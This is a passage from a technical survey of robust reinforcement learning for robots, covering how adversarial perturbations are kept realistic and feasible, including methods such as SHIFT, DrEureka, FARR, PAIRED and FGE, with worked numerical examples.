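| Soup can as target | Cylinder | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Cube as target | Cube | 73% | 50% | 60% |
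| Cube as target | Cylinder | 75% | 53% | 63% |

The robot's approach to the object is stronger evidence than its failure to reach the goal, because a robot can miss its goal for ordinary reasons but seldom drives up to the wrong object by chance. With 30 trials, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 77%. Steady dim or bright light made a moderate difference. Under changing coloured light from a monitor, the robot went to the object in about a third of trials and still missed its goal in half.

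The experiment used the objects to attack a finished policy, but the same constraint would suit an adversary in training. It allows every printable pattern, including ones that no manufacturer would choose. If nobody wants to harm the robot, it will almost certainly never encounter an object with such a pattern. Lee and colleagues are worried about a malicious object in a warehouse shipment, and a designer who shares that worry should count these patterns as realistic. The constraint also excludes many changes, such as a different object shape or fog on the lens.

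### States to which a controller can respond

A description of what is realistic can also cover the states the robot ends up in. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) want perturbed states to be natural. They mean that a state should be close to one that the physics of the application can produce, so an attack on a drone cannot make an obstacle appear from nothing or suspend gravity. They also mean that a controller can be "reasonably expected to generate a meaningful response" in that state. The first condition describes the realistic set, but the second is closer to feasibility, since a robot that has already tipped too far to recover is still in a realistic state.

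To turn the idea into a constraint, Xiong and colleagues run a trained policy and record a trajectory on which nothing goes wrong. The adversary may pick any state s on it and move the robot to a new state s′ within a box of radius ε around s, and the robot continues from there. The designer chooses which coordinates may change. Zhang and colleagues used a similar box for false observations, but this perturbation changes the robot's actual position or speed. The adversary searches for the s′ that brings the robot closest to violating a safety rule, such as a minimum height for its body.

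The choice of ε can easily lose its connection to realism. On simulated walking robots, Xiong and colleagues started at 0.001 and ran 1,000 simulations from randomly perturbed starting states for each of several trained policies. If any policy never failed, they raised ε by 0.0005 and tried again. This gave 0.001 for Hopper and 0.02 for HalfCheetah. They justify the procedure by saying that these benchmarks give no range of acceptable states. But the resulting ε measures how fragile the available policies are, and adding one very sturdy policy could raise it but not lower it. For a simulated F-16, they instead used the ranges of starting conditions specified by the benchmark, such as an altitude between 3,272 and 3,636 feet.

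Even a small ball around a natural state can contain impossible states. If a robot's lower leg is 0.5 metres long, changing the knee angle by 0.02 radians moves the foot by 1 centimetre. If the foot is on the ground, the change can push it into the ground unless the adversary adjusts the other joints to match.

Xiong and colleagues used the states they found to train a detector and a recovery policy, which takes over when the detector raises an alarm. Together, the detector and recovery policy prevented 83% to 98% of the failures on the walking robots and 96% on the F-16. Xiong and colleagues explain the remaining failures by suggesting that no policy may be able to recover from some states, and that the detector and recovery policy may fail in situations unlike those in their training. The success rates do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how much of the natural set is infeasible.

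### Images from a learned model

No one can write down all the images that a camera might produce, but a network can learn from examples. Sun and colleagues start with definitions. A valid state is one that some policy can reach in the undisturbed environment. If V is the set of valid states, the realistic states are

{ s : distance from s to the nearest state in V ≤ δ }

A false image should also fit the preceding frames, meaning that the nearest valid state must have a positive probability given the last few observations. Both conditions take too much computation to check directly, so two networks approximate them.

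One is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. It learned to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It trained only on normal images, so it should reconstruct strange ones badly, and its reconstruction error serves as a measure of how unrealistic an image is. During generation, the attack shifts the image ŝ in the direction

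−∇ ln Q( s, π(ŝ) )

where s is the true state and Q is the value of the action that the policy takes on seeing ŝ. This makes the image more harmful. A further step reduces the autoencoder's error. The attack therefore has no sharp limit. As with the priced adversaries, the designer sets the balance between harm and plausibility, and Sun and colleagues found that a stronger push towards harm produced less realistic images.

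The attack, called SHIFT, has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true preceding frames and may remove a pedestrian from an otherwise correct picture. SHIFT-I uses the false frames that the policy has already seen, so it can show a consistent but false journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table shows results from Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, against a policy that uses its own diffusion model to clean up images. An ordinary policy scores 34.1 when it is not attacked.

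| Change to the image | Score | Steps on which the action changed | Autoencoder's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
| Noise of up to 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Both versions did more damage than noise did, with much lower error. But the attack itself reduces the autoencoder's error, so a low error on the same autoencoder is weak evidence of realism. The error also ranks the images oddly. Noise that changes no pixel by more than 0.4% had more than three times the error of a picture with false contents, and a one-degree rotation had an even higher error. A high error for rotation makes sense in a game, whose screen never tilts, but a loose camera mount on a real robot would rotate the image. An adversary trained under this limit could not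 produce that rotation, even though it could hide pedestrians.

An unrealistic perturbation can also produce a realistic image. An empty crossing is an ordinary sight, but a camera fault that shows an empty crossing whenever a pedestrian is there, and leaves the rest of the image intact, would be very unusual and would probably require someone to tamper with the video feed. If the false images are good enough, it may also be impossible for any policy to withstand them. The policy then has no information about who is on the crossing and can only stay safe by slowing down at every crossing.

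### Traffic that resembles human driving

Learned models have a more natural role when the adversary controls other road users, since their movements really do change the world. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), the search for dangerous scenarios starts from a recorded one. A network trained on real traffic represents the future path of each car by a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns the codes back into paths. The adversary changes the codes of the other cars to minimise

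distance from a crash + a × improbability of the codes + b × distance from the original codes

In this simplified form, a and b are weights. The decoder produces sensible traffic only for codes like those it was trained on, so the two penalties keep the adversary to codes that the decoder handles reliably.

Suppose one number in a code follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving the number away from 0 raises its improbability (the negative logarithm of its density) by half its square, so a value of 1 adds 0.5 and a value of 3 adds 4.5. A designer who prefers a hard limit can forbid all codes for which these increases add up to more than a chosen total. The limit has to apply to the sum over all the cars, or the adversary can have every driver do something rare at once.

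*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) compares an adversarial driver with and without such a model of human behaviour. Without the model, the adversary could brake, accelerate and steer excessively, and caused crashes the paper classes as counter-intuitive, including rear-end collisions at extreme speed and T-shaped collisions. With the model, every crash fell into a natural category. But whether a crash is counter-intuitive depends on the road. At a junction, a driver who runs a red light can easily cause a T-shaped collision, which a model of ordinary driving may wrongly rule out. Such a model may also rule out drunk drivers, who are rare in most recordings.

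As with any prior, a scenario can be plausible even if no policy could survive it, so designers need a separate check for whether a crash was avoidable.

### Written rules

Rules can forbid specific behaviour without any training data. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), the tested car has a safety specification, and the cars around it must obey constraints written in a formal logic such as signal temporal logic. Deep reinforcement learning trains the surrounding cars to make the tested car break its specification while obeying their own constraints. The paper covers two cases, a car driving in front of a tested car that uses adaptive cruise control and a car merging into the tested car's lane.

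Signal temporal logic suits training because it gives a numerical margin as well as a yes or no. Suppose that the car in front must never exceed 35 m/s and never brake harder than 6 m/s². With v for its speed and b for its braking, the margin is

smallest value over time of min( 35 − v, 6 − b )

A car that reaches 33 m/s and brakes at up to 5 m/s² has a margin of 1, so it obeys the rules. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the margin is −2. The adversary can receive a penalty that grows as the margin falls below zero, so the size of the penalty indicates how far it has to correct its behaviour. The designer has to scale the speed and braking terms first, because their units differ.

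The rules in this example allow a car to alternate between hard braking and hard acceleration for an hour. They also forbid a real emergency stop, since many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. A designer can fix both problems by adding rules, but only after noticing them. Traffic law is a poor substitute for a description of how people drive, because training against an adversary that always obeys the law doesn't prepare the policy for drivers who break it.

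### Ranges proposed by a language model

Choosing a sensible range for every physical parameter takes an engineer's time and experience. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to set the ranges for domain randomisation. The method has three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions, with instructions to include safety terms such as smooth movement. Training with each function produces a policy, and GPT-4 uses the scores to write better functions. The best one yields an initial policy.
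2. The method tests this policy in simulators with one parameter changed at a time. For each parameter, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these ranges, selects the parameters to randomise and proposes a narrower range for each. It does this 16 times, and each proposal is used to train a new policy.

GPT-4 also generated explanations for its choices. It limited restitution, which determines how strongly objects bounce, to the lower half of the tested range because the task did not involve bouncing. It varied gravity only slightly to imitate gentle slopes.

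Ma, Liang and colleagues tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 m/s. All rows below the first use DrEureka's reward function.

| Source of the ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers, who also wrote the reward | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 proposals | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best proposal | 1.83 | 5.00 |
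| No randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human designers | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| The full ranges from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the step 2 ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 without the step 2 ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The average is the fairer figure for DrEureka, because one cannot tell from simulation which of the 16 policies will be best on the robot. The average still beats the human designers' result. On a second task, turning a cube with a robot hand, the best policy managed 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the human design. The average was 4.7, and some of the policies dropped the cube. DrEureka also trained the Go1 to walk on a yoga ball. In the laboratory, loosely strapped for safety, the robot stayed up for 15 seconds on average.

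GPT-4's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the ranges from step 2, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that Ma, Liang and colleagues scored them as zero. But the ranges from step 2 show only what the initial policy can handle, which may not be realistic. For the Go1, the friction range was 0 to 10, whereas rubber on dry concrete is around 1. GPT-4 judges what is realistic only in step 3, when it narrows the ranges.

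The test in step 2 doesn't measure the feasible set either. It uses one policy that was never trained on other values, so it can exclude conditions that a better policy could handle. If the initial policy slips on ice, GPT-4 never receives icy floors as an option, however common they are where the robot will work. The test can also admit conditions that are infeasible together, because it changes one parameter at a time. A heavy load and weak motors may each pass even if no policy can handle both at once.

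### Judging a simulator by its pictures

GPT-4 chose these ranges without seeing the robot or its surroundings. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, use a model that can compare images. It looks at a simulated picture and real photographs of the same kind of scene, and rates the simulation from 1 to 10 on lighting, texture, geometry and physical plausibility. A search then adjusts the distribution p of the simulator's parameters ξ to maximise

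average score(ξ) + 0.3 × entropy of p

The entropy is larger for wider distributions, so it stops the search from settling on a single realistic picture.

This works for lighting, but the search also adjusts friction and mass, which hardly show in a still image; a full bottle, for example, looks much like an empty one. If the score doesn't depend on a parameter, only the entropy term affects that parameter's range, and the search makes the range as wide as it can. The ranges that Zeng and colleagues report, 0.3 to 1.2 for friction and 0.8 to 1.5 times the normal mass, therefore probably come more from the bounds of the search than from the pictures.

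On six tasks for a real robot hand, including stacking blocks and pouring, the system succeeded in 78.2% of trials, compared with 65.1% for DrEureka. Evaluators judged the trials without knowing which method they were watching. Replacing the model's ratings with random numbers lowered the success rate to 67.1%. Removing either the touch sensors or the step-by-step training programme lowered the full system's success rate by 8 to 9 points, so these features may account for part of its lead over DrEureka. The paper's text and its table of results give figures for the strongest rival method that differ by a point.

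Language and image models can give a convincing reason for a wrong range. Their proposals reflect what is typical of robots or kitchens in general and miss details such as a worn left motor on a particular robot. Hardware tests exposed the bad proposals in DrEureka, but a description saves less work than it seems to if someone must test it this way.

### The crossing under four descriptions

To compare several limits on the same disturbances, suppose the designer of the delivery robot at the crossing can choose between the original limit of 15 on each pixel, an adversary that may only place or move real objects, an image model trained on a summer's driving, and the rule that multiplies the brightness by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2.

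| Disturbance | Realistic? | Pixel limit | Real objects | Image model | Brightness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating pixel noise | No | Admits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Passing cloud | Yes | Forbids | Forbids | Admits | Admits |
| Pedestrian deleted from the image | Only with tampering | Forbids | Forbids | Admits | Forbids |
| Parked van with a confusing pattern | Yes, but rare | Forbids | Admits | Forbids | Forbids |
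| First snow of winter | Yes | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

If a disturbance had to satisfy all four descriptions, none of these would be allowed. It is more useful to choose descriptions that cover different causes and let the adversary use any disturbance that satisfies at least one. An adversary limited to real objects or changes that follow the brightness rule could use the cloud and the van, but not the noise or the deleted pedestrian. Neither description covers snow, which would have to come from another source, such as winter recordings or a designer who thinks to include it.

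## Excluding tasks that no policy could solve

Even a realistic disturbance can be too severe for any controller to handle. Lanier and colleagues designed Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, to keep such disturbances out of training. A task is the simulator with one particular perturbation θ applied. The adversary may propose any task the simulator can produce, but it receives a large penalty for one that no policy could do well. The designer does not need to know in advance which tasks are impossible.

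### A threshold on the best achievable return

Lanier and colleagues want to restrict the adversary to the feasible set F, in which the best response to each perturbation (the best policy for it alone) returns at least λ. The game is then

max over π of ( min over θ in F of R(π, θ) )

This is the usual robust objective with the feasible set F as the admissible set. Either player may randomise, but the adversary may assign positive probability only to perturbations in F.

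Nobody knows F in advance, so FARR moves the constraint into the payoffs:

R_λ(π, θ) = R(π, θ) if θ is feasible, and C if it is not

C is a large positive number. The protagonist scores C on an infeasible task whatever it does, and since the game is zero-sum, the adversary loses the same amount.

Every equilibrium of the penalised game is also an equilibrium of the constrained game if at least one task is feasible and C is larger than any return that any policy could achieve on any task. Against any policy, the adversary loses C if it proposes an infeasible task and less than C if it proposes a feasible one, so no equilibrium gives an infeasible task a positive probability. If λ is so high that no task is feasible, the adversary loses C whatever it proposes, all policies count as equally good, and the protagonist has no incentive to learn.

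### A bowl in one of three cabinets

Lanier and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary puts the bowl in one of three cabinets: the left one, the middle one (harder to reach), or the right one (locked). The robot cannot see where the bowl is. It can try to fetch the bowl or do nothing, and it loses points if it tries and fails. The threshold λ is 1 and the penalty C is 500. The other payoffs in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

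| | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fetch the bowl | 2 | 1 | −1 | 500 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Without the penalty, the highest score the robot can guarantee is 0, the score for doing nothing, because the cabinet could be locked on any attempt. The adversary only has to use the locked cabinet often enough to make trying pointless. If it puts the bowl in the middle and on the right equally often, an attempt earns 0 on average.

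The best achievable returns for the three cabinets are 2, 1 and 0, so only the left and middle ones are feasible at λ = 1. The penalty keeps the adversary from ever choosing the right cabinet. Trying is better than doing nothing with either of the other two, so the robot always tries. The adversary chooses the middle cabinet, and the robot scores 1.

A small penalty would not work. If C were 0.5, an adversary facing a robot that always tries would go back to the locked cabinet, where it loses 0.5 instead of 1. The robot could then try only half of the time, and its worst case would still be 0.5. Any C above 1 is enough in this game, although the theorem requires more than 2. C needs to exceed the return the protagonist can guarantee itself over the feasible tasks. The designer does not know that figure before training, so it is safer to choose a C far larger than necessary. Lanier and colleagues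 used 50 in their grid task and 1 million on simulated robots.

### Finding the equilibrium with a growing population

FARR uses policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017 for approximating the equilibrium of a two-player game that is too large to write out. It keeps a list of policies for the protagonist and a list of tasks for the adversary, and both lists grow in rounds:

1. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which each player may choose only from its own list. The result is a probability for every policy and every task.
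2. Train a new protagonist policy on tasks drawn with the adversary's probabilities, and add it to the list.
3. Draw three new tasks uniformly at random and add them to the adversary's list.
4. For each new task, train a separate policy, called an evaluator, on that task alone. If the evaluator's return is below λ, the task counts as infeasible, and its payoff is C against every policy.
5. Run the new pairs of policy and task in the simulator to fill in the missing payoffs, and begin again.

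In the grid task, the small game in step 1 takes about a second to solve. The finished protagonist is a mixture that draws one policy from its list at the start of each episode.

Each candidate task needs its own evaluator because feasibility depends on the best return any policy can get on that task, and the protagonist's return can be far lower. The protagonist trains on a mixture of tasks and does not observe θ, so when it searches for a hidden goal, it may reach one corner last, even though a policy trained for that corner would walk straight there. If FARR judged feasibility by the protagonist's return, it would exclude the tasks the protagonist does badly on, which are the ones it most needs to practise. An evaluator trained for one task also cannot be used to judge another, because one that walks straight to the left corner will miss a goal in the right corner.

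So, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* that, for systems without randomness, a safe run proves that a task is feasible, but a failed run may only mean that the policy was weak. Even a dedicated evaluator can therefore remove a solvable task from the protagonist's training if it stops training too early.

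The evaluators also add a lot of computation. Each round trains three evaluators and one new protagonist policy, all for the same number of time steps, so about three quarters of the training goes into measuring feasibility. On HalfCheetah, each policy trains for 7 million time steps, so a round takes 28 million. Each experiment on a simulated robot ran for about three days.

Another limitation Lanier and colleagues name is that the adversary finds tasks by random search instead of learning to propose them. If one task in a thousand were both feasible and hard, an adversary drawing three tasks per round would take more than 300 rounds, on average, to find the first. The robots in their experiments had only two adversarial parameters, so random draws could cover the range reasonably well, but they would cover it much less well in a simulator with fifty.

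### Experiments with lava and sideways forces

Lava World is the 5-by-5 grid task in which plain worst-case training led the protagonist to jump into the lava. The protagonist loses 1 point per step until it finds the hidden goal, for at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15 points, even if the goal is in that cell. A failed search therefore loses 20 points, while an immediate jump loses only about 15. A policy trained for one goal on the platform can reach it within eight steps, losing at most 8 points. Lanier and colleagues set λ to −10, between the −8 for platform goals and the roughly −15 for lava goals, so it separates the two groups exactly.

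The experiments compared FARR with worst-case training (minimax), domain randomisation with uniform draws, and training on regret, an objective that also tries to avoid impossible tasks. Each protagonist was scored by its worst return over the feasible goals only. FARR did best. Minimax and domain randomisation both produced the useless jump. The regret adversary put most of its goals on the platform, but not in the proportions that make a search hardest, and the resulting protagonist had a lower worst-case return than FARR's.

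The method of solving the game also mattered. If the protagonist searches the platform in a fixed order, the adversary hides the goal in the last cell. When the protagonist changes its order, the adversary moves the goal, so both have to randomise. Lanier and colleagues also tried self-play, in which the protagonist, adversary and evaluator learn continuously together. The players' strategies cycled, and neither FARR nor regret training exceeded a worst-case average of −9.

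The other tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Here the adversary picks two numbers, α and β, each up to 10, which set the shape of a beta distribution (a distribution over the values from 0 to 1). At every time step the simulator draws a value X from it and pushes the robot's torso sideways with a force of

200X − 100

in a range from −100 to 100. The average force is 200α/(α + β) − 100. With α and β both at 10, the pushes average out to zero and have a standard deviation of about 22. With α at 10 and β at 0.01, the robot gets an almost constant shove of 100 in one direction, and making progress is practically impossible.

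Lanier and colleagues set λ to −1,000, 0 and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and to 200, 400 and 600 on the other two robots. To find the feasible conditions, they took 11 values of each number and trained seven policies on each of the 121 combinations, or 847 policies per robot. They counted a combination as feasible if the average return of its seven policies reached λ, and they scored each method by its lowest return over the feasible combinations.

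They report that FARR trained robust protagonists at the different thresholds. Minimax training failed throughout because its adversary consistently chose the hardest forces available, which were outside every feasible set. Domain randomisation and regret-based training worked in some settings, such as Hopper at λ = 600, but in others the protagonist did badly under some feasible force. FARR's adversary chose some conditions well inside the feasible region and others at its edge.

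This comparison favours FARR, since it was the only method that received λ, and the same λ determined which conditions counted in the test. The results are good evidence that the penalty has the effect proved in the theorem, but weaker evidence that a designer would get a better robot, because the pushes were not based on measurements of a real environment and all the tests were in simulation. Lanier and colleagues chose tasks whose feasible sets they could calculate, but they expect the findings to apply to some tasks where this is impossible.

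The calculated sets are also estimates. Suppose that three of the seven policies for a combination score 700 and four get stuck at 100. The average is 357, so at λ = 400 the combination counts as infeasible, even though three policies solved it. Using the best of the seven scores would be closer to the definition, provided that each score came from enough episodes to rule out luck.

### Regret

Two years before FARR, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had proposed a way to avoid impossible tasks without any threshold. Their adversary tries to maximise the protagonist's regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a task and the return the protagonist gets:

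regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of R(π′, θ) − R(π, θ)

If a maze has no path to the goal, the best achievable return and the protagonist's return are both zero. The regret is then zero, so the adversary gains nothing from building that maze.

Their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates the best achievable return with a second learner, the antagonist, which plays the same tasks as the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The protagonist and antagonist each play several episodes of a task, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise, but it can also produce a positive estimate when the true regret is zero. If a task returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the players do, the antagonist's best return will usually be 1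 and the protagonist's average will be about 0.5.

Unusually, the adversary in this game often gains most from an easy task. When the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores higher on simpler tasks, so the largest regret comes from the simplest task that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist learns, the adversary has to move on to harder tasks. If the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays a best response to them, the protagonist's policy minimises its largest regret.

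Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, such a policy succeeds at every solvable task. Suppose that a failure always returns between 0 and 1 and a success between 10 and 12. Failing at a solvable task then means a regret of at least 9, while a policy that succeeds at every solvable task never has a regret above 2, so minimising the largest regret rules out such failures. The proof requires that the gap between success and failure returns is wider than the range of returns within either class, and that a single policy can succeed at every solvable task.

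In the experiments, the adversary built mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, those trained against a minimax adversary in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

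In another experiment, the adversary applied torques to Hopper's joints. Its maximum torque rose from a tenth of the protagonist's strength to the full strength over 300 rounds of training, and nothing else limited it after that. From then on, the minimax adversary drove the protagonist's reward to zero. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and its protagonist performed better than the minimax one when the robot's physical parameters changed.

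### How the three objectives differ

The hardest feasible task does not always have the most regret. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot has to choose between a slow and a fast policy before it knows whether it will meet a blocked corridor, a narrow doorway or a long hall.

| Task | Return, slow policy | Return, fast policy | Best achievable return | Regret, slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
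| Blocked corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow doorway | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Long hall | 120 | 200 | 200 | 80 |

If the robot uses the slow policy, a minimax adversary chooses the blocked corridor, because its return of 0 is the lowest. A regret adversary chooses the long hall, where the robot could have earned 80 points more. With λ at 50, FARR's adversary chooses the doorway, which gives the lowest return among the feasible tasks.

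The protagonists also learn different policies. Under minimax, the slow and fast policies are equally good because both earn nothing in the corridor. Under FARR, the robot always goes slowly and earns at least 60 points in any feasible task. A robot that minimizes its largest regret goes fast in 80% of episodes. Its expected regret is then 16 in both the doorway and the hall, and its expected returns are 44 and 184, respectively.

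The regret objective's solution scores 16 points lower than FARR's in the doorway and 64 points higher in the hall. Lanier and colleagues accept that regret is useful for training a broadly capable policy when the designer has no preference among tasks. A designer who needs the robot to score at least 50 points everywhere has to use FARR's solution, while one who expects mostly long halls would be better off with regret.

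The policy FARR learns also depends on λ. At λ = 100 the doorway becomes infeasible, and the robot learns the fast policy because only the hall is still feasible. At λ = 0 the blocked corridor counts as feasible, since the best achievable return there is 0, and FARR reduces to plain minimax training.

### The choice of λ

The designer therefore still sets a limit by hand, in units of return instead of newtons. On the cart that braces against pushes, a policy that knows a push of P newtons is coming can earn 200 − 5P, up to the motor's limit of 12 N. Above that, the pole falls and the best return is 20. Each λ then has the same effect as a cap on force:

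| λ | Feasible pushes | Protagonist braces for | Return in use, 8 N push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | Up to 5 N | 5 N | 17.5 |
| 160 | Up to 8 N | 8 N | 160 |
| 140 | Up to 12 N | 12 N | 140 |
| 20 | All, up to 50 N | Nothing | 20 |

Any λ above 20 and up to 140 gives the same feasible set, so a designer who only wants to exclude pushes that no policy could withstand doesn't need to choose λ precisely. Matching the real pushes in the workshop, which reach 8 N, requires a λ of 160, and the designer would already have to know the 8 N maximum to work out that value.

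Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest return an ideal policy would get in any condition it meets in deployment. They say a designer might know a suitable value if there is a known lower bound on what is achievable in the real environment, or if the designer doesn't care what the robot does below a certain level of performance. The second case could arise when a warehouse robot has no open path to its shelf. If neither applies and the adversary controls many parameters, they think searching for one good λ may still be easier than searching for dozens of ranges and the rules that connect them.

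But a single threshold λ cannot separate realistic from unrealistic conditions. Suppose the cart may have to work on a sloping floor, where the best achievable return is 130. The simulator can also halve gravity, which is unrealistic but makes balancing easy and allows a return of 190. A threshold of 160 admits half gravity and excludes the slope, and lowering it to 130 admits both. No value of λ admits the slope alone, because λ filters conditions only by difficulty and half gravity is easier than the slope.

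The obvious remedy is to first limit the adversary to realistic perturbations, using a description or a set of measurements, and then use FARR's penalty to exclude those that no policy could handle. FARR would keep the corridor's 15 N trolley bumps out of training, but the cart would still meet them, so the designer needs to know which perturbations the penalty has removed. Without them, the protagonist also never practises falling with less damage, which may matter on expensive hardware.

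### Tasks that one policy cannot tell apart

Tasks that are feasible one by one may still be too much for a single policy that cannot tell which one it faces.

The trained protagonist may not reach a return of λ on every feasible task, even if every evaluator is perfect. Suppose a goal is hidden on the left or the right, and the protagonist gets one guess, worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An evaluator trained on the left goal always guesses left and earns 1. The evaluator for the right goal also earns 1, so both tasks are feasible at λ = 1. But a protagonist that always guesses left earns 0 when the goal is on the right. The best it can guarantee is an expected return of 0.5, by guessing at random. With ten hiding places, each evaluator would still earn 1, but the protagonist could guarantee only 0.1.

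Excluding infeasible tasks may not prevent the collapse that FARR was designed to avoid. If a wrong guess scores −2 and the protagonist may decline to guess for a return of 0, a random guess earns (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average. Declining every time therefore gives the protagonist its best worst-case return. Both tasks are feasible at λ = 1, so the adversary never incurs the penalty, yet the protagonist learns to do nothing, like the robot in front of the locked cabinet. Minimizing regret does no better on the original version of the game, where the protagonist's largest regret is always at least 0.5.

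With more information, one policy can earn 1 in both tasks. A sensor that detects the goal would be enough, and so would a second guess without penalty. The policy of So and colleagues is given this information, because it takes θ as an input. A robot can use such a policy only if it knows or can measure θ at run time. That is reasonable for the weight of a parcel it has just put on a scale, but much less so for the friction of a floor it has not yet touched.

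Without that information, the designer could look for the largest set of tasks on which a single policy reaches λ. In the guessing game at λ = 1, the left goal alone and the right goal alone are both such sets, and they are equally large. The designer could not choose between them from the returns and would have to find out where the goal usually is.

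## Learning the solvable set and adjusting perturbation strength during training

FARR trains a separate policy to test whether each task its adversary proposes is solvable, which takes up about three quarters of the training. Several other methods learn what is solvable from runs they already need. They record which conditions a policy has survived, or estimate how much return the policy can still earn under a given perturbation. Most of them also adjust the adversary's limit as the protagonist improves.

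### Learning from safe runs

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), which So and colleagues published in February 2026, deals with tasks in which the protagonist only has to stay safe. An episode returns 0 if the robot never enters an unsafe state and −1 if it does. The protagonist observes a parameter θ, which sets the starting state, the physics and the unsafe states. FGE looks for the largest set of θ values on which a single policy can stay safe, and trains that policy at the same time.

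The method assumes a deterministic system, where the same actions from the same start always have the same result. One safe run therefore proves θ feasible, but a failed run doesn't prove it infeasible. Because the protagonist observes θ, feasible parameters never conflict as the hidden goals on the left and right did.

FGE keeps a list of every parameter that has ever produced a safe run. It also needs a guess about the parameters that are not on the list, but an ordinary classifier would need reliable examples of both classes, and only the safe runs are reliable. So and colleagues therefore train a network on a mixture. A share α of its examples comes from the list, with the label "feasible". The rest comes from the protagonist's latest runs, and each of these has the label "feasible" only if the run was safe. A network that fits the mixture perfectly gives θ the score

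score(θ) = [ α f(θ) d(θ) + (1 − α) p(θ) ρ(θ) ] / [ α d(θ) + (1 − α) ρ(θ) ]

where f(θ) is 1 if θ is feasible and 0 if not, and p(θ) is the probability that the present policy stays safe. (This can lie between 0 and 1 because the policy chooses its actions partly at random during training.) The density of θ is d(θ) on the list and ρ(θ) in the latest runs.

Suppose α is 0.9, the two densities are equal, and the policy is safe 20% of the time. A parameter on the list then scores (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.92. An infeasible parameter scores 0, because it is never on the list and no run with it is safe.

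| Parameter | Policy safe now | Score, α = 0.9 | Score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 20% of runs | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| On the list | Never | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Feasible, but no run has been safe yet | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible | Never | 0 | 0 |

FGE counts a parameter as feasible if it scores at least 0.5. A condition therefore stays classified as feasible even if the protagonist forgets how to handle it, at least while the two densities are equal. The last two rows have the same score, so the classifier cannot distinguish an impossible condition from one that has not been solved yet.

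The experiments used an α of 0.5, which makes the densities matter more. If a parameter on the list is nine times as dense in the latest runs as on the list, and the policy is safe in 20% of the runs with that parameter, its score is (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.28. FGE then treats the parameter as unsolved and keeps practising it, which does little harm. Scoring an infeasible parameter too highly would be worse, and the formula rules that out only if the network fits perfectly. A real network interpolates between neighbouring parameters, so it may make this mistake when an infeasible parameter lies next to a feasible one.

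### Exploration and rehearsal

In So and colleagues' experiments, 88% of training episodes used parameters from the explore distribution, which FGE samples by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that the classifier scores below 0.5. Another 10% came from a rehearsal buffer, and 2% were plain random draws.

One FGE test task shows how exploration makes rare, hard starting positions more frequent in training. A falling agent has to steer past obstacles. Of its starting positions, 90% are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard, so random sampling picks a hard start once in 10,000 episodes on average. Once FGE has solved the easy starts, it explores only the remaining 10%, of which a thousandth are hard. Hard starts then appear in about 0.088% of episodes, nearly nine times as often as with random sampling.

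Nearly all the other exploration in this task uses impossible starts. These are less harmful here than in the lava task, because a protagonist that receives θ as input can behave badly in an impossible condition and still behave well in the next. They mainly waste computing time, though some interference between conditions is likely because a single network handles them all.

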